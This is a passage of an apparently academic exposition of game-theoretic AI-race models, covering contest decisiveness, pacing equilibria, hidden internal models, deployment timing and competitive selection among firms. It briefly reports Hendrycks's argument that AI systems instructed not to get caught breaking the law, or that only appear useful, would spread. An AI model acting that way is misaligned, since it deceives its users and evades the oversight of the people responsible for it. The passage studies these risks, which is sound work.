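In the original model, the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a contest between two states that is partly luck. If a state's score is higher than its rival's by g, its chance of winning is

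1/(1 + exp(−dg))

where d is what they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time at d = 1, 73 per cent at d = 5 and 88 per cent at d = 10. As d grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck makes the race safer because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by less. In the no-information case with m = 1 and e = 1, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives a risk of 42 per cent at d = 10, 31 per cent at d = 5 and zero at d = 2, compared with 50 per cent when the highest score always wins. They prove that risk rises with decisiveness under no information and private information. Under public information, they show only that a very decisive race is riskier than one that is almost entirely luck.

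In their model, public information is more dangerous than private information only if the race is decisive enough. In their example, with m = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the ranking switches at d = 6, where a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time. As luck becomes more important, two states that know they are close both raise their safety quickly, since undercutting the other's safety no longer guarantees victory, while states that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. Having no information remains at least as safe as having private information at every level of luck, and higher enmity never makes the race safer.

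Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with the Cold War missile race. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race under private information, in which a state that thinks it is behind takes risks. (Participants who were behind in a laboratory race also chose the unsafe option more often, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).) But states in the model have correct beliefs about the range of capabilities their rival might have, while the United States had badly overestimated a weaker rival. The case therefore illustrates the effect of a mistake at least as well as the effect of private information.

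The atomic bomb is a better example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States was spending far more to build a bomb quickly. The war also intensified in those years, so the change can't be attributed to decisiveness alone. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and treat it as fixed and known to both states.

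They also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. A race may involve many dangerous tests, and the eventual loser carries out some of them. Suppose the winner's precautions determine a share γ of overall safety and the loser's determine the rest. Without information and with a fully decisive race, equilibrium safety is

s = m[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)]/(2e)

again up to a maximum of 1. At m = 1 and e = 1, this is γ/2. If the two states matter equally, the risk is 75 per cent instead of 50. Each state now gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer.

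Whether a second dangerous project encourages restraint depends on how much worse a disaster is than losing. This is why the result here differs from the earlier two-action game, in which a second dangerous project could make Safe the dominant choice. In that game, the harm to each developer from a disaster was nine times the prize, so a developer that expected to lose still had a strong reason not to add to the danger. At e = 1, a loser has no such reason, because it is equally badly off whether its rival succeeds or causes a disaster.

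### Choosing how to spend scarce resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the earlier models, a team's capability is fixed and one team always wins. In this model, the firms' spending also determines how soon AGI arrives, so a regulator can use the model to study the timing of AGI as well as its danger.

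The result about the number of competitors still mostly holds. When the same industry resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms until their number passes a critical level, above which they race even though the expected value is negative. As Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), staying out wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe. Racing despite a negative expected value puts firms in the "suicide region" described earlier, except that here the number of firms determines whether they are in it.

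Armstrong's scale can't show this directly because it has no payoff for a world in which nobody builds AI. If that world is worth 0, success is worth 10, a rival's success is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −90, then e is 0.1. With m = 0.1, two uninformed teams each choose a safety level of 0.5. Winning is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, which is worse than if nobody built AI, but the teams in that model can't call off the race.

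The critical number of firms also matters for limits on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but its effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical number. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could then delay AGI but make it more dangerous. These theoretical results come from a working paper and don't establish which side of the critical number today's industry is on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism and focuses on estimating the size of the different incentives to race.

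Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to go more slowly and safely, because its competitors respond by slowing down too. This can also happen in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose there are two teams without information, with m = 1 and e = 1, and team A publicly binds itself to full safety before team B chooses.

If B kept its safety at 0.5, A would win only one race in eight, and the risk of disaster would fall only from 50 to 44 per cent. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's picture of a danger that one actor can hardly change. But B now does best by raising its safety to 0.82, because it still wins two races in three at that level. A's expected payoff is then 0.33 and B's is 0.54, both up from 0.25, and the risk of disaster falls to 12 per cent.

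B must be able to check A's commitment. Once B has chosen 0.82, A could raise its expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.43 by secretly lowering its safety to 0.70. If B suspects this, it has no reason to choose 0.82.

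## Adding time: when rivals can observe and respond

In a one-shot race, team A can break its promise of full safety without consequences, because team B has already made its only choice. AI developers release one system after another over several years, and each can change course when it sees what the others are doing. The simplest way to model this is a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times.

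### How repetition can sustain cooperation

In the arms race with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a country gets 3 for arming alone, 2 if both refrain, 1 if both arm and 0 for refraining alone. Suppose the two countries play every year, with no known final year, and each sees what the other did the year before. Both follow a strategy called a grim trigger, refraining until either country arms and then arming forever.

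Let δ be how much a country values next year's payoff compared with this year's. Refraining forever is worth 2/(1 − δ). Arming is worth 3 this year and 1 in every later year, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). With the usual labels for the payoffs, refraining is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = ½

The threat deters arming at δ = 0.75, where refraining is worth 8 and arming 6, but not at δ = 0.4, where refraining is worth 3.3 and arming 3.7.

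The number δ also has to account for the chance that there will be a next year. If the contest has a 40 per cent chance of ending each year, a δ of 0.75 falls to 0.45, which is too low to sustain restraint. If both countries knew which year would be the last, they would arm in that year because no punishment could follow. Neither would then have a reason to refrain in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so both would arm from the start.

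Slow detection also makes cooperation harder. If a country can arm for two years before the other notices, the condition becomes δ² ≥ ½, so δ must be at least 0.71. With a four-year delay it must be at least 0.84.

The general result is the folk theorem. Roughly, if players are patient enough and can see each other's moves, any feasible average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. In the arms race, that means more than 1 a year. Permanent restraint can therefore be an equilibrium, but so can many worse outcomes, and arming every year is still an equilibrium too.

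Suppose each country chooses once, at the start, between the grim trigger and always arming. At δ = 0.75, the average payoffs per year are:

| | B uses the grim trigger | B always arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the grim trigger** | 2, 2 | 0.75, 1.5 |
| **A always arms** | 1.5, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

Repetition has turned the game into a stag hunt. Neither country is tempted to exploit a cooperative rival anymore, but each will cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least one-third likely to do so. Repetition can also help companies keep prices high without a formal agreement, so cooperation among the players may harm outsiders.

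### Two firms and a safety threshold

Capabilities accumulate in an AI race, so it is not quite a repeated game. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh account for this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which they wrote in September 2026, when AI executives were calling for developers to "pace the frontier".

The model has two profit-maximizing firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 to 1, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same hazard, which is the rate of disaster per unit of time. This hazard may increase as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

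Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(aAᵢ − bAⱼ), with a > b > 0

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. Racing means developing at speed 1. Two firms that are level with the threshold can instead pace, which means developing at speed g so that they stay level with it.

The simplest case has a constant hazard h above the threshold. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. If both firms start level with the threshold and earning 1, the values of racing and pacing forever are:

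- both race: 1/(r − (a − b) + h)
- both pace: 1/(r − g(a − b))

Pacing is worth more when h > (1 − g)(a − b). The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together.

A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. The growth it gives up is (1 − g)a, so racing remains the best reply to a rival that always races as long as h is at most (1 − g)a. These two cutoffs define three regions. The last column uses a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5.

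| Hazard | Equilibria | Better for both firms | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(a − b) | racing only | racing | below 0.5 |
| between the cutoffs | racing and pacing | pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| above (1 − g)a | pacing only | pacing | above 1.0 |

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does. The table covers simple strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the threshold. A grim trigger can also sustain pacing in the middle region, where the threat to race is credible because racing is a best reply to racing.

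With a constant hazard, the discount rate doesn't affect either cutoff. Patience mattered in the yearly arms race because a country that cheated got a full year of extra gains before the other responded, whereas here the rival responds at once.

Below the lower cutoff, the firms are in something like deadlock, since both prefer racing together to pacing together. Between the cutoffs, they are in a stag hunt, and this is where racing can be an equilibrium even though both firms would be better off if both paced.

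### Slowing down alone

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in the middle region, with an effective hazard of 0.9 and r = 3. When two firms are level with the threshold, each gets 0.4 if both pace and 0.3448 if both race, so each does 16 per cent better when both pace.

Suppose one firm is level with the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. The leader could slow to the threshold's speed until the rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time. If the rival is committed to racing, the leader will have to start racing again once they are level. In that case, slowing down gives the leader a short period of safety but loses its lead. It is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start.

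If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370. The rival races until it catches up in either case, so the leader can't tell beforehand which kind of rival it faces. On these figures, the leader should slow down if it sees at least a 17 per cent chance that the rival will pace after catching up. This threshold is low because slowing down for a rival that keeps racing reduces the leader's value by only 1.5 per cent.

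A larger lead takes longer to give up. With a lead of 0.2, the leader needs to be 48 per cent confident that the rival would pace before pacing is worthwhile. With a lead of 0.3, it does better to keep racing even if it is certain that the rival would pace. In this example, a pause is easier to start when the firms are close together.

### Why low risk locks in racing

The model implies that pacing is hardest when the technology is fairly safe. At a hazard of 0.4, each firm gets 0.417 if both race and only 0.4 if both pace. A firm that races is always at the frontier, so it faces the same danger whether or not its rival races, and it earns more if its rival is slower. It can therefore guarantee itself at least 0.417 by racing. The threat of a race won't make it pace, because it prefers a joint race to joint pacing.

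A lower hazard can therefore lead to more disasters. With a constant hazard of 0.4, two racing firms have an 86 per cent chance of disaster within five units of time. At a hazard of 1.1, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and if two firms start at the threshold and then pace, they face no risk. A high hazard helps less if capabilities start far above the threshold. The leader may then keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean losing growth for a long time while the danger continued.

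Below the lower cutoff, the firms prefer to race even after counting the loss of their own profits, so the harm from racing falls mainly on outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted wider social losses. Liability could make them do so, provided they could still pay after a disaster.

Faster safety progress also helps, because pacing then gives up less growth. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.45, this changes the only equilibrium from racing to pacing. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even when g is close to 1, if the rise is gentle enough.

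### Hidden internal models

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which a new model stays hidden inside the firm for a fixed time L before the firm deploys it. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can race for time L before its rival finds out, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can't close that lead if both race from then on.

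With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, breaking the arrangement is worth

1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L)

compared with 0.4 for continuing to pace. The two are equal at L = 0.61, so pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than that. Repeating the calculation for other hazards gives:

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
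| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | any |

The average wait for a disaster in a race is 1.1 units of time at a hazard of 0.9 and 1.7 at a hazard of 0.6. Pacing therefore remains possible with a lag of up to about half the average wait at the higher hazard, but only about a twentieth at the lower one. Hidden models matter most when the hazard is barely high enough for pacing to be possible.

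The paper concludes that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company. It assumes that hidden models create no profit or danger until they are deployed. This assumption is questionable because developers also use new models internally, where the models can cause harm before release.

### When information makes a race safer

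In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, more information made disaster more likely, but here it makes pacing easier, mainly because firms can respond to what they see. In the one-shot race, teams learn about capabilities that are already fixed and then choose their safety level once, so nobody can retaliate against a team that cuts corners. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh, likewise says that questions of observation and coordination over time don't arise in the one-shot model.

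Adding responses to the one-shot race changes its result even if the payoffs stay the same. With two uninformed teams, m = 1 and e = 1, each expects 0.5 if both are fully safe and 0.25 in the equilibrium. A team that cheats on a fully safe rival expects at most 0.544. If the teams ran this race repeatedly and saw each other's safety level after each one, a grim trigger could sustain full safety when

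δ ≥ (0.544 − 0.5)/(0.544 − 0.25) ≈ 0.15

so even quite impatient teams would remain safe. This only helps if there is another race to come. If the first powerful AI settles the contest, the one-shot model is the better guide.

*Racing to Ruin* models firms that can never restart development once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither pushes the technology past a certain limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If news of a stop arrives late, each firm would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, so both go past the limit while they wait.

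The paper then lets each firm suspect that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria. Faster detection can at first eliminate the immediate-stopping equilibrium, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof. Once detection is fast enough, that equilibrium returns, since a firm that stops first can count on its rival to notice and follow quickly.

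### Waiting until a technology is safer

Time also lets developers learn. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper from 2022, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe examine whether rival states will wait to learn more before they deploy a powerful technology. Two states compete to be the first to use it. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Each state has some chance of learning more every period, and one that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can deploy without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1 to both states, where e is enmity and lies between 0 and 1.

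A simple calculation shows when waiting is stable. Suppose the states are tied and both plan to wait until the technology is safe. Each will win half the time, so each expects −e/2. If one state instead deploys the weaker version now, let w be the chance that this ends the race, including a chance d that it ends in disaster. Its expected payoff changes by

we/2 − d

With w = 0.5 and d = 0.05, a state does better by deploying early if enmity is above 0.2. It may therefore risk a disaster that it considers five times as bad as losing, even though the technology would eventually become safe if all sides waited.

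As in the pacing model, reducing a risk can encourage states to take it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives an example in which one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. If deploying the most capable version carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster, both states always deploy it. Above about 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and both deploy the weaker version if the other catches up. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. The paper suggests that partial improvements to autonomous weapons could have this effect if governments have so far held back because the weapons make mistakes. A large enough improvement would still make a disaster less likely.

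Helping a laggard catch up could reduce or increase the danger. If enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology has a reasonable chance of winning, the laggard deploys it despite the risk. Catching up can then make the laggard more careful, because greater knowledge lets it achieve the same performance more safely. If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, it waits, and the race is safer while the gap remains.

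Both states observe each other's knowledge perfectly in this model, yet they may still deploy too early. A successful deployment ends the game, so the loser cannot retaliate. The paper also considers only strategies that depend on the current state of the race, which excludes promises enforced by responses to past conduct. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact that could be self-enforcing, in which the leader shares some of its technical findings and the laggard stays out of one area of technology in return. The leader has reason to keep sharing because the laggard could otherwise resume racing.

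### How far the pacing result extends

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, but a grim trigger doesn't necessarily require more patience when there are more firms. In the earlier example of ten developers sharing the harm from risky releases, a developer that breaks a pact gains 0.7 once and then gets −2 per round instead of 0. The pact holds if δ is at least 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If each firm has a 2 per cent chance per round of wrongly appearing to cheat, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is 4 per cent with two firms and 18 per cent with ten. Under a grim trigger, a single false alarm would start a permanent race. More forgiving strategies avoid this but punish real cheating less. The firms may also want to forgive real cheating, since in the middle region they can both gain by returning to pacing. But a firm that expects to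 be forgiven has less reason to fear punishment for cheating.

More firms can also strengthen the incentive to race. In an illustrative calibration from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. But each lab in that model commits to a fixed research share, so the figures don't show whether labs could restrain one another by responding over time.

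The pacing model also assumes that both firms know the hazard. Permanent pacing has to be worthwhile for each firm, so it won't happen if either one believes, even wrongly, that the hazard is below the lower cutoff.

The model assumes that safety progress costs the firms nothing and continues at the same speed whatever they do. In practice someone has to fund the research, and a firm that does so raises the threshold for its rival as well as for itself, so each has a reason to let the other pay. If this free-riding lowered g from 0.5 to 0.3, the cutoffs would rise to 0.7 and 1.4, and pacing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.6.

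Forcing labs to do more safety work may not solve this by itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses the same three-lab calibration to model raising the share of computing power each lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, but the labs also increase the share they devote to capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which offsets part of the benefit.

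Finally, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, no firm can win the race for good. A firm that cheats gains a lead, but its rival can still punish it by racing, which lowers the cheater's profits and exposes it to disaster. If a lead could give one firm lasting control of the market, or one state a decisive military advantage, the rival's response would come too late. Anyone who argues that developers can sustain a pause without outside enforcement therefore has to show that rivals would detect cheating before the cheater's lead became decisive.

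## Choosing between equilibrium and competitive selection

In the models so far, players compare their options, and a developer goes Fast because it expects to gain. An industry can also become careless without anyone making that comparison, if careless firms outgrow or replace careful ones. This process, called competitive selection, needs a different kind of model.

Suppose careful firms hold 90 per cent of a market and grow 2 per cent per period, while careless firms hold the other 10 per cent and grow 5 per cent. The careful firms' share falls to 68 per cent after 50 periods and to 33 per cent after 100, even though by then they have grown to about seven times their original size. No firm has changed its conduct, and none needs to know what the others are doing.

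### The replicator equation

Let x be the careful firms' share, and let g₁ and g₂ be the growth rates of careful and careless firms. In continuous time, the share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g₁ − g₂)

This is the two-type case of the replicator equation. With any number of types it becomes

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

where fᵢ is the growth rate of type i and f̄ is the average growth rate of the whole market. A type gains share whenever it grows faster than average.

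The factor x(1 − x) makes the change slow while one type is rare. In the example, the careful share falls by about a quarter of a percentage point per period at first, and by nearly three times as much once the market is evenly split. Over the first ten periods it falls from 90 to 87 per cent, which an observer might dismiss as unimportant.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, lists three conditions for selection, taken from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The members of a population must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. The example meets all three conditions because both kinds of firm exist, each keeps its conduct, and their growth rates differ. If any one condition were missing, selection would not change the share of careful firms.

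The conditions aren't specific to genes, so they can apply to firms, ideas or software. They also don't determine which trait wins. If customers' trust made careful firms grow faster, those firms would take over the market under the same equation.

### What selection acts on

The economist Armen Alchian applied this reasoning to firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that owners facing an uncertain future can't know which action will maximize profit, but firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting. He compared them to travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, when only one road has petrol stations. The travellers who get far will all be on that road, though none of them planned it. The conduct of surviving firms is therefore weak evidence that anyone calculated how to maximize profit.

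Allan Dafoe extended a similar argument to whole societies in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and reshapes society. Dafoe proposed military and economic competition as the mechanism, since a society that rejects a useful technology may lose out to one that adopts it. He added that the scale of analysis matters, because people may have much choice over one technology in one place but little over the long-run direction of a competitive system.

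In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) applies the idea to human extinction. A robust agent-agnostic process, such as a war or an economy, depends little on which agents carry out which parts of it. If one company declines to automate a job, another will. This resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of whether one agent could change the danger, applied to roles in an economy.

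Critch's argument holds only if taking care slows a firm's growth. A firm whose AI systems served its customers and shareholders well might automate as fully and grow as fast as its rivals, in which case competition would not favor careless firms. Someone who predicts that selection will eliminate careful firms has to show which precautions slow growth and by how much.

Selection can also remove a person from a role while the business survives. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) imagine a business owner, Alice, who writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire specialists in search rankings, so she hires some to design her layout, then choose her headlines, and finally write the posts. They also contrast a Nash equilibrium with a "program equilibrium", in which players submit computer programs to act for them and none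 has an incentive to replace its program altogether.

Alice's story combines competitive selection with strategic choice. Competition for rankings puts pressure on Alice, but she decides each step, and each may be her best response. Critch and Krueger want researchers to look for roles in which nobody would gain by replacing the human. Their trivial example is a game that rewards only a player who passes a check for being human.

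Hendrycks treats the AI systems themselves as the competing units. Suppose some companies instruct their systems never to break the law, and others instruct theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and companies will copy it more often. Hendrycks calls such systems "selfish", meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend anything. However, buyers and developers do much of the selecting. Hendrycks lists both being useful to the user and merely appearing useful as traits likely to spread, so the outcome depends largely on whether buyers can tell useful systems from those that only appear useful.

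*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove a selection pressure that has protected people. States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to educate citizens and extend their rights. Harmful ideologies have had limits too, because the communities they ruined tended to lose out to others. If AI systems can do the work and spread the ideas, a state or culture that neglects people no longer falls behind for that reason. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who replace humans to eventually displace those who resist doing so.

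AI's role in this argument is to change which institutions grow. But *Gradual Disempowerment* also describes people who stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives firms more reason to automate. That mechanism depends on expectations, so an equilibrium model fits it better than a selection model does.

### When selection leads to a Nash equilibrium

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the arms race, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a large population of firms meets in random pairs, and each type's growth rate rises with what it earns. If a share x cooperates, then on average

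- a cooperator earns 2x
- a defector earns 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x.

Defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators, so they take over. The average payoff is 1 + x, where x is the share of firms that cooperate, so it falls from 1.9 when 90 per cent cooperate to 1 when none do. The population ends at the Nash equilibrium even though no firm has worked out its best reply.

With the stag hunt payoffs, a cooperator earns 3x and a defector 1 + x, so cooperators grow faster only if they already make up more than half the population. In the earlier version, each country had to believe that the other was at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate, whereas here the threshold applies to the actual share of cooperators.

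As these examples illustrate, in large populations whose members meet at random, every stable state of the replicator equation is a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium in which a player would strictly lose by changing alone is stable. A modeller can therefore often use Nash equilibrium to find where selection ends, without claiming that anyone calculates their best strategy. The modeller still needs the replicator equation to find which equilibrium the population reaches and how long that takes.

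Equilibrium and competitive selection can predict different outcomes when only a few firms compete. In the earlier game, where each Fast project added its own 10 per cent risk of disaster, Safe was the dominant choice. A lone Fast developer expects 0, less than the 5 it would expect by staying Safe, but its Safe rival expects −9. If investors move money to whichever developer does better, the Fast one attracts it. Selection depends on relative success, so a harm that hits all rivals equally does not put the firm that causes it at a disadvantage.

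A firm's owners may also want something other than growth. The careful owners in the opening example might know that carelessness would bring faster growth and still prefer to run careful firms. Each would then be playing a best reply, given their own preferences, while losing market share to careless firms.

### A race in which players copy success

Selection can also work through imitation. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), pairs of players race through W development steps to a prize B, with a smaller benefit at each step. Unsafe players avoid the cost of precautions and work s times as fast, but a setback wipes out their earnings with probability p. Inspectors may also catch them at any step, in which case they lose that step's benefit. Some players start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Players occasionally compare their results with another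 player's, and the better the other's strategy has done, the more likely they are to adopt it.

In a short race the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. If both players are safe, each gets half the prize. Han and colleagues show that this is better for them than both being unsafe when

p > 1 − 1/s

but that imitation favours safe play only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. In the range between them, which the paper calls the dilemma zone, players would do better if all were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads.

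Treating the same payoffs as a one-shot game adds a threshold at 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 per cent when s = 1.5, where unsafe play stops being the best reply to a safe rival. The table gives approximate payoffs for this value of s, as multiples of the prize per step (B/W).

| Risk of setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe alone | Safe alone | Game | Imitation favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | deadlock | unsafe |
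| 50% | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma | unsafe |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0 | stag hunt | unsafe |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 | stag hunt | safe |

In the last two rows, the Nash condition allows either outcome, but the imitation model predicts that the population will spend most of its time near the risk-dominant one.

Han and colleagues warn against regulating every race. When the probability that unsafe development ends in disaster is below 33 per cent, in their "innovation zone", enforcing safety makes the players worse off. When it is above 78 per cent, safe conduct spreads without enforcement. In a long race, where earnings at each step matter more than the final prize, safe conduct can spread even when the players would earn more by taking risks. They recommend less monitoring in that case.

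This warning depends on how the model measures welfare. The model averages payoffs over time, so finishing sooner counts as a gain even when both players speed up, and it counts only the racers' payoffs. In the 20 per cent row, moving from safe to unsafe play raises the pair's combined payoff from 1 to 1.2, so an expected harm to outsiders of more than 0.2 would reverse the conclusion. Han and colleagues also find that adding teams beyond two in short races enlarges the dilemma zone and eliminates the zone where safety spreads unaided, because a single unsafe team is enough to win.

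### Small groups and shared thresholds

LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, use a similar imitation process to ask when researchers will follow ethics guidelines that nobody enforces. They simulate 100 researchers who form random groups of size N. A researcher who complies gives up a fraction c of their resources. If too few people in a group comply, then with probability r everyone in it loses a fraction m.

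Complying helps a researcher only if it brings the group up to the threshold. The expected gain is therefore

rm × (the chance of being decisive) − c

Suppose half of the group must comply and rm is 0.5. A lone actor is always decisive, so complying is worthwhile at any cost below 0.5. In a group of four, an actor's chance of being decisive is at most 44 per cent, so complying can be worthwhile only at costs up to 0.22. In a group of 20, that limit falls to about 0.09.

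Those are the best cases, in which a third to a half of the population complies. When hardly anyone complies, one more person can't bring a group of four to its threshold, so universal defection is stable. A mixture of compliance and defection can also be stable, because some people defect when nearly everyone complies and one more isn't needed. LaCroix and Mohseni simulate random errors to find out which state the population is in most of the time. They conclude that agreements should be voluntary and modest in scope, require little sacrifice, and start in small groups.

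The advice about small groups depends on each group suffering only from its own failure, which may be true of damage to a laboratory's reputation. If one laboratory's failure could harm everyone, dividing the industry into smaller groups would make nobody more decisive, because the relevant group would still be everyone.

### Who "everyone" is when firms come and go

Claims (a) and (b) compare payoffs for a fixed list of players, and selection changes the list. In the growth example, no firm is worse off than it was at the start, so claim (b) fails if the players are firms. But if careful production causes 1 unit of harm per unit of sales and careless production causes 4, average harm per unit of sales rises from 1.3 to 3.0 over the 100 periods, even though no firm has become more dangerous.

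If the careful firms go bankrupt, their careless rivals may be better off, in which case the outcome isn't worse for everyone. Counting only the survivors would bias the comparison towards firms that did well. But survivors can also end up worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns 2.8 when 90 per cent of the population cooperates, but only 1 when the cooperators have gone.

A modeller can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing outcomes for people who exist whichever firms survive, such as owners, workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two such outcomes. Under "relative disempowerment", people may grow richer while losing influence over the economy, so they are worse off only if they value the lost influence more than the extra wealth. Under "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs, and claim (b) would hold for almost any human player.

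Adding AI systems to the list wouldn't settle whether their welfare counts, because fitness in Hendrycks's argument measures only how widely a system spreads.

### When selection is too slow or too weak

The speed of selection depends mainly on the gap between growth rates. The table shows how long careful firms take to fall from 90 to 50 per cent of the market.

| Careful growth per period | Careless growth per period | Periods |
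|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 225 |
| 2% | 5% | 76 |
| 2% | 10% | 29 |
| 100% | 150% | 10 |

If a period is a year, selection in the first two rows is too slow to explain much about AI, but selection in the last row could matter within a decade. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to face a "significant competitive disadvantage", which could describe any of the last three rows.

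Hendrycks argues that selection among AI systems could be fast because its speed depends on the number of generations, and software can go through many generations in a short time. This is correct but incomplete, because rapid copying produces no selection if all versions spread equally well. How much better some versions spread than others in each generation matters as much as the number of generations.

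Careless firms may also fail more often. If a careless firm has a 2.9 per cent chance per period of a failure that destroys it, its average growth falls to that of a careful firm, and any higher risk gives careful firms the advantage. Luck also matters when there are only a handful of developers, because one failed product could shift market shares more than years of differences in care.

Selection also weakens when firms change their conduct. Suppose accidents or regulators lead a fraction q of the careless firms, measured by size, to become careful each period. With the original growth rates, the careful share then changes at roughly

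dx/dt = (1 − x)(q − 0.03x)

and settles at q/0.03. It would be one third if 1 per cent of careless firms changed each period, and two thirds if 2 per cent did. At 3 per cent or more, careful firms would eventually hold the whole market. A modest but steady rate of reform can therefore defeat selection in this example.

A single effort at the start to persuade most firms to be careful achieves much less. If only 1 per cent of the market were careless at first, careful firms' share would still fall to half of the market after about 159 periods, 83 periods later than if 10 per cent were careless at first.

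### Feedback and opposition

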